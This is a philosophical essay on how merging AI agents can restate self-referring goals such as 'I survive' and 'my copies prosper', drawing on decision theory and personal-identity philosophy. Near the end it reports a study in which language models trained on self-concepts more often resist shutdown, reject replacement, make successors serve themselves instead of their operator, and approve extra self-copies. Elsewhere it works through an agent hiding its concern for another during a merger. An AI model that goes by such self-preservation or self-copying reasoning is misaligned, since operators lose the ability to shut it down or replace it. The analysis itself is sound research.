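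Similarly, "A survives" is false at a world without A and "A is never destroyed" is true there, as in the table. Turner's method needs a goal stated as a sentence. If A's goal is only a list of scores for centred worlds, the list doesn't determine how to fill in the missing rows. A must still use lotteries if it thinks some worlds without it are better than others.

### When several things fit

A rule may also pick out more than one individual. Suppose A's rule is "a process that runs program P", and A scores a single process by its computing power: 0.3 for 10 units, 0.8 for 50, 0.98 for 90 and 1 for 100. If several processes run P, A could add up their scores, take the highest, or count only the process that started first.

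| World | Sum | Maximum | Earliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One process with 100 units | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two processes with 50 units each | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The original with 10 units, a later copy with 90 | 1.28 | 0.98 | 0.3 |
| Ten processes with 10 units each | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The three methods rank these worlds differently. The sum ranks ten poorly supplied processes highest. That would change the result of the merger with B described earlier, where equal weights led to an even split with a merged score of 0.7. Ten processes running A's program would score ½·3 = 1.5 even though B's copies got nothing. B could insist on rescaling A's function so that its best outcome is 1 again, but then a single process with all 100 units would score only a third on that function.

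Adding scores also requires a meaningful zero. If we subtract 2 from each process's score, one process with 100 units scores −1, ten processes with 10 units each score −17 in total, and an empty world still scores 0 because it has no scores to add. This reverses the order, even though the shift doesn't change A's preferences about a single process. To use the sum, A has to specify what kind of existence counts the same toward the total as no process at all, and the axioms behind utility functions don't determine that.

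Using the maximum avoids rewarding duplication, but the maximum is the same whether the merged agent keeps the other processes running or shuts them down. One of those processes may be the one that agreed to the merger.

Counting only the earliest process identifies one individual, unless two started at the same moment. If the rule is "the earliest process still running", the merged agent can raise the score in the third world from 0.3 to 0.98 by shutting down the original, because the copy then becomes the earliest. But if the rule is "the earliest process that ever ran", shutting down the original reduces the score to 0.

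If an agent uses "I" to mean one particular process, it should choose that last wording or a pointer to the same process. If A would be content for any process running its program to survive, the maximum is a better fit. The sum suits goals about how well a whole group does, but such goals also require choosing between totals and averages.

### Whether the merged agent can find A

A well-defined goal can still fail to guide action. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library in an example Lewis borrowed from Perry, could replace "I get out" with "Rudolf Lingens gets out" and still not know whether to go up or down. Restating the goal removes the "I" from the utility function but not from the agent's beliefs. The merged agent still needs to know which machines it controls to predict what its actions will do.

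The merged agent must also be able to tell which process is A. Suppose a crash leaves two processes, one of them A, and enough power for only one. The records are gone, so the merged agent gives each process a 0.5 probability of being A. Saving either one has an expected score of 0.5 for A's goal, so the goal gives no reason to prefer one. If an old log would identify A, reading it raises the expected score to 1, and the merged agent should give up anything worth less than 0.5 on A's scale to read it. If the rule for identifying A relies on something that no evidence could reveal, A's goal has no influence on this choice, however large its weight.

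A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* argues that AIXI can't locate itself in the universe, because AIXI is uncomputable and every world it considers is computable. The commenter adds that a computable version would have to be exponentially larger than itself to model itself. Another commenter objects that AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict observations, and we needn't read them as models of AIXI. The merged agent's task is easier in one way, because it has to find A rather than itself, and A may be much smaller than it is. But if its hypotheses only predict observations, A's rule has to specify what in those hypotheses would count as a process.

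Before merging, A can test its rule on altered versions of the actual world. It can imagine that someone moves it to another machine, changes its serial number, restores an old backup beside it or shuts it down. In each case A should decide directly which process it would call "I" and how good the outcome would be, then compare its answers with U_A. It should also check whether the merged agent could identify the same process from the evidence it would have. B also has reason to run these tests, because a mistake in A's rule can take away B's whole share, as the sum over ten processes did.

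## Fixing the referent before or after copying

The answers A gets from testing its rule also depend on when it runs the test. If someone copies A, the process that called itself "I" may have two successors, each using "I" only for itself. A can therefore bring one goal to a merger with B before the copying and a different one afterwards, although its code and the wording of its goal stay the same.

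### One choice at two dates

Dai describes a small case of this in a comment under *Where do selfish values come from?* Someone is about to copy an egoist, A. Afterwards, one of the copies, A1, will choose either to keep (1 unit of pleasure for A1) or to give (2 units for the other copy, A2).

Before the copying, A regards both copies as its future self and expects to be either one with equal probability. If A1 keeps, A expects ½·1 + ½·0 = 0.5 units. If A1 gives, A expects ½·0 + ½·2 = 1 unit. A therefore hopes A1 will give. But once A1 knows that it is A1, keeping is worth 1 to it and giving is worth 0, so it keeps. Dai concludes that the egoist would want to change itself into some other kind of agent before the copying.

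Restating the goal in the third person at each date gives two different functions. If u(w, i) is the pleasure of individual i in world w, they are

before: U(w) = ½·u(w, A1) + ½·u(w, A2)

after: U(w) = u(w, A1).

Both functions take only a world as input, so both pass the swap test. The test can't tell A which one to use.

A1's ranking changes when it learns which copy it is, which may be some time after the copying. Suppose both copies wake up in identical rooms and don't yet know who will choose. Each still has an even chance of being A2, so each would sign an agreement that whoever chooses must give. If each instead replaced "I" with a pointer to its own process at that moment, A1's pointer would pick out A1, and A1 would still keep as soon as it learned its role.

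The earlier function also assumes that A cares equally about both copies. If A thought that only the original process would be itself, it would have no reason to average. It would want A1 to keep if A1 were the original, and to give if A1 were the new copy.

### Merging each version with B

Suppose A's side merges with B, and the merged agent makes the choice in A1's place. It can also hand the whole machine to B, a third option that leaves both copies with no pleasure. B can use any leftover machine time, and scores keeping at 0.2, giving at 0.4 and the handover at 1. Both versions of A's goal have a best score of 1 and a worst score of 0, so neither needs rescaling. With equal weights, the merged scores are as follows.

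| Option | A's goal, restated before | A's goal, restated after | B's goal | Merged, using "before" | Merged, using "after" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| Give | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Hand over to B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The merged agent gives if A restated its goal before the copying, and keeps if A1 restated it afterwards. B gets 0.4 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so B prefers the earlier restatement. With other numbers, B could have preferred the later one.

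Bargaining over the weights can't correct for this. In the earlier version, giving scores higher than keeping under both goals, so no positive weights would make the merged agent keep. In the later version, giving and the handover score equally under A's goal, but the handover scores higher under B's, so no positive weights would make the merged agent give. The two versions lead to the same choice only when A's weight is below 0.375 (if the weights add up to 1), in which case both merged agents hand the machine to B.

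The later version ignores A2, which now exists and has a goal of its own. Suppose all three merge, with a weight of ½ for B and ¼ for each copy. The scores are then 0.35, 0.7 and 0.5, as in the earlier version. No agent had a reason to object before the copying, but A1 now does. It can refuse to merge and then keep, which is worth 1 to it, whereas this merger is worth 0.

Even if A1 agreed, the parties would still have to decide how to weigh A1's pleasure against A2's. The earlier function counts a unit of pleasure equally whichever copy has it. If the parties instead rescale each copy's function so that its best outcome is 1, A2's 2 units become 1. The merged score for giving then falls from 0.7 to 0.45, so the merged agent hands the machine to B. If A restates its goal before copying, it also settles this weighting while it still cares about both copies.

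### Which selfish agents would rewrite themselves

Dai's three designs for a selfish agent behave differently in this case.

| Design | What it favours before copying | What A1 does once it knows its role | Reason to rewrite itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal about its own perceptions | Give | Keep | Yes |
| Fixed goal, with a description that fits both copies | Give | Give | No |
| Goal that narrows with observation | Give | Keep | Yes |

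If A1's goal narrows as it makes observations, A1 stops caring about A2 once it observes that it is the one choosing, because A2 doesn't observe this.

The fixed design gives the same ranking at both dates whatever the description is, but the description may have odd results. If it fits only A1, A2 inherits a goal about A1's pleasure and will work for A1 to its own detriment, so few people would call A2 selfish.

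Dai tests the three designs with a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you to pay, for example, 1 unit. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you 2 units, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½·2 − ½·1 = 0.5 units, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of 0. Once you have seen tails, paying just costs you 1 unit. According to Dai, agents of the first and third designs refuse, so they are not reflectively consistent, which means that they would choose to change how they make decisions.

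One commenter works this out for a simplified version of AIXI, the theoretical reward maximiser, that considers two environments, one for each side of the coin. Once this agent learns that the coin landed tails, it gives the tails environment a probability of 1 and sees no benefit in paying. Another commenter doubts that this settles the question for AIXI itself, because those of its hypotheses that correctly model the mugging might imply that it should pay. When someone asked whether the mugging was the only objection to perception-based goals, Dai offered the copying case. The copying case is the better example for a merger because it needs no predictor and the agent that misses out really exists.

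### Freezing and rewinding

An AI whose goal narrows as it makes observations would freeze its current values, because it judges its decision procedure by that same procedure. Humans judge theirs by something Dai calls "normativity" or "philosophy", which he finds mysterious. A human might decide that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and go back to the values they had before.

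A1 brings the later function to the merger if it freezes its values after learning its role, and the earlier one if it rewinds them to the day before the copying. Dai points out that rewinding further, to before the first observation, leaves an agent that isn't selfish at all. A1's goal would then include B's pleasure, which would count twice in the merged sum, once through each goal. B would therefore have good reason to freeze its own values and encourage A1 to rewind.

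He mentions a third possibility: keeping the "irrational" decision theory because we value having one that isn't too alien to us. He doesn't choose between the three. The third is the least useful for an agent about to merge, since a goal that keeps changing with its holder's observations gives no fixed function to put in the sum.

The advantage of rewinding to the day before the copying is that A existed then, knew it would be copied, and could have bound both copies to an agreement. Rewinding to that day gives A1 the values that A would have chosen to fix. An agent that rewinds further back, to before its first observation, may reach a point at which it could not yet have chosen anything.

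### Updateless decision theory

Dai also proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), which removes the conflict between dates in another way. An ordinary agent updates its probabilities after an observation and then picks the best action. A UDT agent instead uses the probabilities it started with to choose a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation it might make. It therefore pays the mugger. *Another attempt to explain UDT* uses the sentence "You're all your copies at once" to describe how such an agent thinks before it learns where or when it is.

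Dai's 2023 list of open problems in decision theory begins with the problem that indexical values are not reflectively consistent. He remarked that UDT "solves" this only by assuming that the agent has no such values. UDT's utility function scores whole histories of the world, so it has the form U(w) and omits the i in u(w, i). Humans seem to have indexical values, and Dai asked what they should do about that.

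UDT therefore doesn't determine which restatement A should use. A UDT agent gives if it has the earlier function and keeps if it has the later one. It can value A1 above A2 if it always does so, but it can't start doing so when it discovers that it is A1. Someone has to choose the function before applying UDT, and the date affects that choice.

### Is it irrational not to care about one's copies?

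Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, replied to Dai that it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about your copies, so not caring about them is irrational. She compared it to hyperbolic discounting, a common pattern in human preferences. *Updateless Decision Theory*, by abramdemski and JoshuaFox, describes a person who values $100 in one week as much as $200 in two weeks. If both dates are a year further off, they much prefer to wait the extra week for the $200, but when the $100 is only a day or two away, they would rather take it. Their earlier and later selves disagree, just as A1 and A2 do. Kosoy grants that people may really have both kinds of disagreement, but holds that rational agents should resolve them by negotiating internally until they act as one coherent agent.

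Dai answered that he still considered most of the problems on his list wide open, and moved the discussion to a different problem. He didn't say where he thought the comparison failed.

One defense of Kosoy's view is that someone could exploit an agent whose ranking changes. Suppose that before the copying, a dealer offers A a contract that makes A1 give, for a fee of 0.1 units that A1 will pay. A accepts because the contract raises the average from 0.5 to 0.95. After the copying, the dealer offers to cancel the contract for another 0.1 units, and A1 accepts because it can then keep instead of giving. A1 ends up with 0.8 units instead of the 1 unit it would have had without the dealer, and A2 gets nothing either way. The two deals therefore leave the copies worse off by both the earlier and the later function.

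In *Rationality and Future Discounting*, Ahmed (2018) uses exploitation in this way to challenge a respectable reason for caring less about the distant future, which is that less of you will be around then. He argues that the standard version of this reasoning can justify only a form of discounting that makes people exploitable and is therefore irrational. A1 might similarly neglect A2 because A2 is not A1, and would be open to a similar objection.

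However, if A foresaw that A1 would cancel the first contract, A could escape the dealer by refusing to sign it. Nobody would then lose any fees, but A1 would still keep rather than give. So the argument from exploitation shows that A should plan for what A1 will do, not that A1 should give. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, finds it surprisingly hard to explain why some ways of caring about time are rational and others are not, so the comparison with discounting is less secure than it first appears.

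Internal negotiation also requires each side to have something to offer. If A1 chooses today and A2 will face the same choice tomorrow, they can agree to give both times and get 2 units each, instead of the 1 unit each they would get by keeping. But in Dai's case there is only one choice, and A2 can offer A1 nothing in return.

### Agreeing before the first observation

A commenter called cousin_it makes a similar argument in response to *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility* (Skalse, 2018), the source of the earlier example of two identical programs that each try to gain resources for themselves. cousin_it argues that this conflict can arise only if the agents aren't very smart. A very smart agent would have changed its goal at startup, before it observed anything, to a sum of the selfish goals of all its copies, each weighted by the agent's prior probability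 of being that copy.

In Dai's case, equal probabilities produce the earlier function, but unequal ones can change the choice. If A thinks it has a probability p of being the copy that chooses, keeping is worth p and giving is worth 2·(1 − p), so A favours keeping when p is above ⅔. The copies will therefore agree to give only before they have strong evidence about their roles.

Skalse accepts that some agents might adopt a shared goal in this way, since it could be a very easy way to enforce cooperation. But he argues that any agents with different preferences have a reason to cooperate when enforcing cooperation would leave them better off than conflict. If that were enough to rule out his example, it would also imply that two very intelligent agents are in general unlikely to have different utility functions. cousin_it responds that identical programs reason identically until they observe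 something, so their agreement hardly counts as a trade. Agents with different code have to predict each other, and nobody yet knows how to formalise trade on that basis.

This answer works for A1 and A2 but not for A and B, because copies that start from the same state can reach the same decision without communicating, whereas A and B have to negotiate their weights. The argument therefore supports mergers between copies more strongly than mergers in general.

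Chris van Merwijk, another commenter, lists practical obstacles. An agent may need an external device to reprogram itself, so it would have to make observations first. It may not know that it has copies. Changing its goal may also require major changes to its design, as it would for two human sociopaths who wanted to adopt the average of their goals. cousin_it agrees that the argument was mostly about idealised UDT agents. For A, not knowing about copies matters most, because an agent that doesn't expect to be copied has no reason to write its copies into its goal.

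### Agents that made no commitment

Suppose the moment has passed and A made no agreement. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* gives A1 a defence based on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which treats you today and you tomorrow as separate decision-makers. What is rational for tomorrow's self depends on today's self only as it might depend on any other agent. A sequence of choices may leave both selves worse off, but neither chose the whole sequence, and the later self has to decide only what to do now.

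DiGiovanni accepts that the earlier self should bind the later one if it can, but he denies that intending something binds anyone. If I endorse a social norm, that doesn't oblige other people to follow it, and in his view it doesn't oblige my later self either. In his example, a driver rescues you from a desert in return for your promise to pay in the city. Your mother, who cares about your survival as much as you do, meets you both there, and the frail, harmless driver demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do it, because you are already safe. DiGiovanni thinks your later self has no more reason to pay than she does.

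His examples mostly concern selves that have the same values but different evidence. A1 has a stronger case for keeping than they do, because its goal concerns a different individual from A2's. He also objects to arguments that appeal to what an earlier self would have wanted when no such self existed. If an operator installs the same program on two new machines, no running agent ever expected to become both. The programs can still reach an agreement when they start up, but if they learn their roles before they have time to think, keeping breaks no earlier plan.

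I think DiGiovanni is right about what A1 has reason to do if nothing binds it, and that Kosoy is right about what A has reason to do before the copying. A should restate its goal at that point and write the new version into the code that both copies will run. If B meets A1 only after the copying, B should find out whether A did this. B can check a goal written into A1's code, but A1 may have no reason to carry out a plan that A only intended.

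## Stating what counts as surviving, and whether a merger does

Fixing A's goal early settles which process "agent A" names at the time of the merger, but not which later processes still count as A. A merger may rewrite A's goal, move its memories into another program or stop its process. These outcomes can't be scored against the goal "agent A survives" until A supplies a criterion of survival. Noonan (2003), in *Personal Identity*, distinguishes such a criterion, which states what survival consists in, from evidence of survival. A serial number may help the merged agent recognise A, but it is only evidence.

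### Four criteria and three mergers

The simplest criterion is that A survives as long as the process now running as A keeps running. This resembles the view that a person survives as long as their body does. A process can change everything in its memory and still be the same process, just as a body can gradually replace its matter. But restarting A from a saved file would create a new process and so, by this criterion, a new agent.

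A could instead identify itself with its stored code or, if it is a language model, with its weights, the numbers set in training. It would then survive a restart, and it could run on several machines at once. But strictly, it would not survive any change to the code or weights, and it would survive on a disk that nobody ever reads. If A also wants to keep running, its goal has to include that separately.

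Many philosophers prefer psychological continuity as the criterion of survival. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) builds it from direct links, such as the link between an experience and the memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. Two stages of a life are connected if such links join them directly, and continuous if a chain of overlapping links does. We normally assume that people remember only their own experiences, so Parfit introduces a wider notion, the q-memory. A q-memory seems like a memory and depends on a past experience in the way memories do, but the experience may have been someone else's. A merged agent could therefore q-remember A's past without being A. Merely looking things up in A's logs, as a historian would, does not count as q-remembering.

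Finally, A could identify itself with its goal and count itself as surviving as long as some system pursues that goal. This makes sense if A wants paperclips, but it is circular if A wants its own survival, because A then survives as long as something pursues A's survival. A tiny program that had this aim and only kept itself running would satisfy this criterion.

Dai described the first two mergers below. In the first, the agents jointly build a successor, and in the second, they jointly rewrite their goals. In the third, an absorption, A keeps running, takes over B's memories and machines, and adopts the weighted sum, while B shuts down.

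| Criterion | New agent replaces A and B | Both keep running with a rewritten goal | A absorbs B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same running process | Both end | Both survive | A survives, B ends |
| Same stored weights or code | Both end, unless the new agent keeps their files | Both survive if the goal is in a separate file; both end if the rewrite alters the weights | A survives if its weights stay the same; B ends unless A keeps its file |
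| Psychological continuity | Both survive in part if the new agent inherits their memories and plans | Both largely survive | A largely survives; B survives in part if A inherits its memories and plans |
| Same goal | Both end, unless a share of the sum is enough | Both end, unless a share of the sum is enough | Both end, unless a share of the sum is enough |

The agents can use different criteria for survival. Suppose A counts itself as surviving only if its own process continues, while B is content if its goal has a share in the sum of goals that the merged agent pursues. Both then survive if A absorbs B and gives B's goal that share. They would be wrong to build a new successor instead, even though that plan is more symmetrical, because A's process would end.

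In *Causation and memory theories of personal identity*, Pruss (2018) lists four possible accounts of what happens when people merge: (1) one particular person continues, but we don't know which; (2) there was only ever one person, wholly present in two places; (3) there was one person, half in each place; or (4) the merger ends the old person and a new one comes into being. Pruss objects to the first because it requires a fact about identity deeper than the facts about memories, brains and bodies. A goal that depended on such a fact would be useless to a merged agent, because the agent could never find out whether it had achieved the goal.

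### Parfit on fusion

In Parfit's fusion case, two people's bodies grow together while they are unconscious, and one person wakes up who q-remembers both lives. Their desires have to combine as well. If one intends to visit Venice and the other Padua, the new person can have both plans. If one hates red hair and the other loves it equally strongly, the attitudes cancel out and the new person is indifferent. An equally weighted sum of their utilities gives the same result, since 1 and −1 for red hair add up to 0.

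Parfit thought that seeing fusion as death was less absurd than seeing division as death, because each person who results from a division is just like the original. But many people welcome treatments that change some of their traits and desires, and he thought only the very self-satisfied would see such changes as death. People about to fuse could also choose a partner as carefully as people about to marry, perhaps after a "trial fusion". He concluded that fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly a failure to survive, and that what matters in survival can have degrees.

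In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit discusses a machine that makes a replica of him on Mars but leaves him on Earth with only a few days to live. He can talk to the replica, so they are two people. He argues that his prospect is still not nearly as bad as death, because being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival. Two AIs that followed Dai's first procedure would be in a similar position, because they must be running to check their successor before it replaces them. Their successor would be less like A than a replica is, because B contributes to it too. On Parfit's view, A would survive to a degree that depends on how many of A's memories, plans and traits the successor keeps.

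Parfit (1987) later agreed with a critic that fusion "raises many doubts", and added that he had given it little more than a glance. A program that stores its memories and plans in files avoids some of these doubts, because it can specify exactly what its successor will receive.

A more serious objection draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick's view, as Noonan reports it, that our concern for the person who will be us is not simply proportional to how closely that person continues us. Noonan thinks this refutes Parfit's claim if the claim describes what people care about, but not if it recommends that they care about something else. A can allow for the objection by using lotteries to score a partial survivor, as it did for its other outcomes. A successor that preserved 60 per cent of A's psychological connections might then score 0.6, 0.9 or 0.

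### Nozick's closest continuer

Under Nozick's closest continuer theory, from 1981, identity is all or nothing. A later individual is A only if it grows out of A, continues A closely enough, and does so more closely than anything else. A must also be the later individual's closest predecessor. The theory does not specify how to measure closeness.

A new agent that draws equally on A and B is the closest continuer of both, but it has no closest predecessor, so both A and B end. If a new agent takes more of its memories and traits from A than from B, and enough of them, A survives as the new agent and B ends. When A absorbs B, A survives unless it takes in so much from B that B becomes the closer predecessor.

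The theory has trouble if A and the new agent overlap for a while, because a running A is its own closest continuer. An extract from Nozick's book in *closest continuer, closest predecessor and the quandary of overlap situations* (2010) considers a similar case, in which surgeons transplant half of a sick person's brain into a new body and the old body lingers. The person in the new body may still be the original if the old body lingers for a minute, but if it lingers for three years, the original person dies with it. Nozick doesn't find a satisfactory rule for the cases in between, so two agents planning a handover over several days couldn't be sure what his theory implies.

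The main objection is that survival comes to depend on facts we would ordinarily consider irrelevant. *Personal Persistence and Post-Mortem Survival* raises this objection for people who divide, but it also applies to mergers. Suppose closeness is measured by how much memory each agent contributes, and A contributes 40 gigabytes to the new agent. A survives if B contributes 30 gigabytes but not if B contributes 50, even though A's contribution is the same in both cases.

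In another of Noonan's examples, a machine replaces one person's memories and traits with those of a second person, whom it leaves unchanged. On Nozick's theory the first person has not survived, because the second is now the closer predecessor of whoever has the first person's body. If the machine instead produces exactly the same memories and traits without drawing on the second person, the theory allows the first person to have survived. Noonan finds this absurd, since the same changes have taken place in the same body.

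He himself holds that any sufficiently strong line of psychological continuity is the history of some person, even if other lines join it or branch off from it. By this standard, A and B could both survive a merger, as two agents who share one later process.

A successor that draws equally on A and B might therefore count as partial survival for both on Parfit's view, the end of both on Nozick's, and full survival for both on Noonan's. A only has to determine which account fits what A wanted, not which philosopher is right about people. Nozick's account has a practical disadvantage as part of a merged goal. The merged agent could raise A's score from 0 to 1 by erasing enough of B's memories to make A its closest predecessor, although A would gain nothing else.

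### When the merger itself ends A

In the earlier example, A and B divided 100 units of computing power, and a merged agent with equal weights chose an even split. Now suppose A identifies with its running process, and the agreement stops that process before the new agent makes its first decision. B's copies are on other machines and keep running. The new agent can't restart A's process, so U_A is 0 for every outcome it can bring about. Its total score is w_A·0 + w_B·U_B, so it gives B's copies all 100 units. It would do the same if A's weight were 0.99, because A's term is now part of the constant in Harsanyi's formula, which doesn't affect any choice.

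The constant can also be high. If A identifies with its weights, and the agreement seals them in an archive that the merged agent can't alter, U_A is 1 whatever happens afterwards. A has achieved its goal, but any weight it bargained for in the merged agent's goal is useless. If A also wanted computing power to run on, it should have included that in its own goal.

One way to avoid the trap is to let the new agent start first and decide later whether to stop A's process. U_A then differs between the outcomes, so the decision depends on the weights. Another way is to choose a form of merger in which A keeps running. A shouldn't adopt a criterion just because it makes the proposed merger count as survival. If A would previously have given up other things it values to keep its process running, a function that gives the highest score to any successor with A's memories no longer predicts A's choices,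 so it is a new goal rather than a restatement of the old one.

If the old goal is left as "I survive", "I" refers to the merged agent after the merger, so both agents' weights go towards the merged agent's survival. Suppose A and B each give half their weight to surviving and half to a product, paperclips for A and staples for B. With equal weights, the merged agent gives ½ of its total weight to its own survival, ¼ to paperclips and ¼ to staples. It gives none to the survival of A or B, and it may use more resources to protect itself than either of them would have wanted.

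If A and B both count the merged agent as themselves, the goal "I survive" happens to be accurate at first, but it stops being accurate if the merged agent later merges with a third agent and passes on the same words. A restatement that includes the criterion for survival would still apply, because it would specify, for example, how much of A's memory the next successor has to retain.

### When one agent cares about the other

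A may also want B to survive. Let S_A be 1 if A survives and 0 if it doesn't, and define S_B in the same way for B. Suppose A cares half as much about B's survival as about its own, while B cares only about itself:

U_A = S_A + ½·S_B

U_B = S_B.

With equal weights, the merged agent maximises

½·U_A + ½·U_B = ½·S_A + ¾·S_B.

B's survival counts twice, once through B's goal and once through A's. If only one machine still works, the merged agent saves B, which scores 0.75, instead of A, which scores 0.5. Acting alone, A would have saved itself. A's concern for B has weakened A's position in the merger, so A has a reason to conceal that concern.

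The economist Paul Milgrom argued in 1993 that this sort of double counting is a reason to leave concern for others out of welfare calculations. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, derives a similar conclusion from two axioms. In Mori's model, an outcome has one part for each individual, which here would be what happens to A and what happens to B. All the agents, including the merged one, have von Neumann-Morgenstern preferences over lotteries.

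Under the axiom of mutual independence, an agent is indifferent to how its own prospects are linked to other agents'. Suppose one coin toss decides whether agents A and B both keep running or both stop, and another decides which one of them keeps running. Each agent has an even chance of surviving either toss, so if A's preferences satisfy the axiom, A is indifferent between the two. Its utility function can then be split into a self-regarding part, about what happens to A, and an other-regarding part, about what happens to B.

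The axiom of individual sovereignty requires the merged agent to rank two lotteries as A does when they differ only in A's prospects, and as B does when they differ only in B's.

From these axioms, Mori proves that the merged agent must maximise a weighted sum of the self-regarding parts alone, with positive weights. In the two-agent case, if two lotteries differ only in how they link A's prospects to B's, A is indifferent between them by mutual independence, so the merged agent is too, by sovereignty. The merged agent's utility function is therefore the sum of a part about A and a part about B. Sovereignty requires the part about A to rank A's prospects as A does, so it can differ from A's self-regarding utility only in scale and zero point. The same goes for B. Concern for others can affect the merged goal only by changing the weights.

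This allows the double counting in the example, because the function ½·S_A + ¾·S_B is already a weighted sum of self-regarding parts. A's concern only increases B's weight. The theorem excludes concern that conflicts with what the other agent wants for itself. Mori calls such concern paternalistic, and gives the example of a society that requires a car passenger to wear a seatbelt because the society is more averse to risk than the passenger is.

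Leaving out paternalistic concern can make both agents worse off by their own goals. Suppose each could run with or without safety checks. Each gains 0.1 by running without them but loses 0.5 if the other does. If both drop the checks, each agent's score changes by 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so both prefer to keep them. The self-regarding sum omits the 0.5 losses, so dropping both sets of checks counts as a gain of 0.1 for each agent. The merged agent therefore drops them whatever positive weights it uses.

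Mori accepts that this approach gives up Harsanyi's unanimity condition, and notes that many writers find the condition less compelling when people care about one another's outcomes. That may be a good reason to limit what a government does to its citizens, but it is a weaker one for a merger, because A and B can refuse to join. In the safety example, they would do better with a simple contract requiring both to keep the checks. Mori also discusses an opposite result by Eden and Piacquadio, who keep a version of unanimity in a related model and find that other-regarding preferences then almost entirely determine what society does.

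Sovereignty also has less force when the agents compete for the same resource. Mori extends the theorem to cases where only some combinations of individual outcomes are possible, and finds that sovereignty's strength depends on which combinations those are. Suppose A and B's copies must use exactly 100 units between them. B's prospects then determine A's, so two lotteries can't differ only in what A gets. Sovereignty therefore doesn't restrict how to divide the units. It is also unclear where a goal about paperclips belongs in this model, because paperclips aren't part of what happens to A or to B.

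Mori separately proposes choosing the weights based on how much each individual cares about everyone, but the theorem behind this proposal requires at least three individuals. A and B can correct the imbalance themselves by giving A's full goal a weight of ⅔ and B's a weight of ⅓. The merged score is then ⅔·S_A + ⅔·S_B, which counts each agent's survival equally. This keeps A's concern for B in the sum and still respects unanimity. They only have to bargain over the total weight on each agent's survival instead of the weights on the two goals.

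Goals that refer to each other's satisfaction need more care because they may not define consistent utilities. Suppose A and B each value the other's utility half as much as their own survival. Writing S_A and S_B for the value each places on its own survival, we get U_A = S_A + ½·U_B and U_B = S_B + ½·U_A. Solving these gives U_A = 4/3·S_A + 2/3·S_B, which is an ordinary utility function over outcomes. But if each agent valued the other's utility as much as its own survival, the equations would imply S_A + S_B = 0, so no pair of utility functions could satisfy both in a world where either agent survives. The agents would have to restate their concern in terms of what happens to each other instead of each other's utility.

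### What language models treat as themselves

To separate self-regarding from other-regarding goals, we need to know where one agent ends and another begins, which is unclear for language models. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes how "I" in a model's answers can refer either to the underlying model or to something confined to a single conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes two further candidates based on the persona, the character whose behaviour the model is predicting.

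Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained models to use "I" for one particular thing and then tested their choices. They used five open-weight models and five referents: the weights, the running process, the model family, the goal and the preferences. For each referent, they wrote 1,200 short dialogues stating what "I" refers to and what would change or end it, without stating any preference, intention or value. They trained each model separately on each set of dialogues, which gave 25 variants.

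In one scenario, a maintainer proposes to end the thing a variant identifies with but leave its performance unaffected. In others, the variant must decide whether an identical deployment elsewhere is itself, and whether to let an identical or unrelated deployment replace it. Hao and Ho drew 64 answers per scenario from each variant and compared them with the original models' answers. The table shows averages over the five models.

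| "I" refers to | Change in rejecting the end of that referent (percentage points) | Says an identical deployment is itself | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specified (original model) | – | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | +45 | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Running process | +52 | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| Model family | +27 | 39% | 74% | 28% |
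| Goal | +8 | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | +24 | 83% | 84% | 13% |

Most of these answers fit the criteria the models learned. Variants that identified with their weights usually accepted a shutdown if the same weights would keep running elsewhere, but variants that identified with their process usually refused. The study didn't test a successor that combined two models, so it can't show which variants would regard a merger as survival.

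Another scenario is closer to Dai's plan of building a third AI. The model has developed its own successor for an operator and must choose whom the successor will follow. The original models chose the operator in 96 per cent of answers. Variants that identified with their family, goal or preferences made the successor a continuation of themselves in 48, 44 and 43 per cent of answers, respectively. If agents like these built a successor together, each would have reason to check what the other had taught the successor about who "I" is.

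All these results are about what models say they would do. The models had no tools and no access to their weights, and they chose between options in imagined situations. Hao and Ho also trained each variant only once. A variant might have learned to give answers that fit its description of itself without acquiring any goal that would guide its actions elsewhere. B therefore shouldn't infer U_A from A's account of what A is. B would learn more by seeing what A gives up, in a real choice, to keep a process running or preserve a file.

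Hao and Ho also asked the models whether to make an extra copy of their current deployment, although the copy would do no useful work. The original models approved in 15 per cent of answers. Variants whose referent can exist in several places at once approved in 42 to 53 per cent, although their training dialogues contained no suggestion that more copies would be better.

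## Counting copies when the goal is that "my copies prosper"

B's goal, "my copies prosper", is about a group whose size can change after the merger. To restate the goal, B must first specify which processes count as copies and how to combine their individual prosperity into one score.

Membership is easiest to define by descent. B can point to one event, such as the start of process 12 on machine 4, and define its lineage as that process, its copies, their copies, and so on. The starting point matters because B may already have copied itself. If one copy, B2, restates the goal, "my copies" could mean only the copies that B2 makes, which leaves out B2's siblings. When the goal names the whole lineage instead, every member that inherits it works for the same group.

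### Four ways to score a lineage

Suppose a copy's welfare ranges from 0 to 1, and B values a life at 0 no more than the copy's absence. B might care about the lineage's total welfare, its average welfare, the welfare of its best-off member, or only whether at least one member survives.

| World | Total | Average | Best-off member | At least one survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
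| Three copies at 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| One copy at 0.9 and nine at 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Twenty copies at 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

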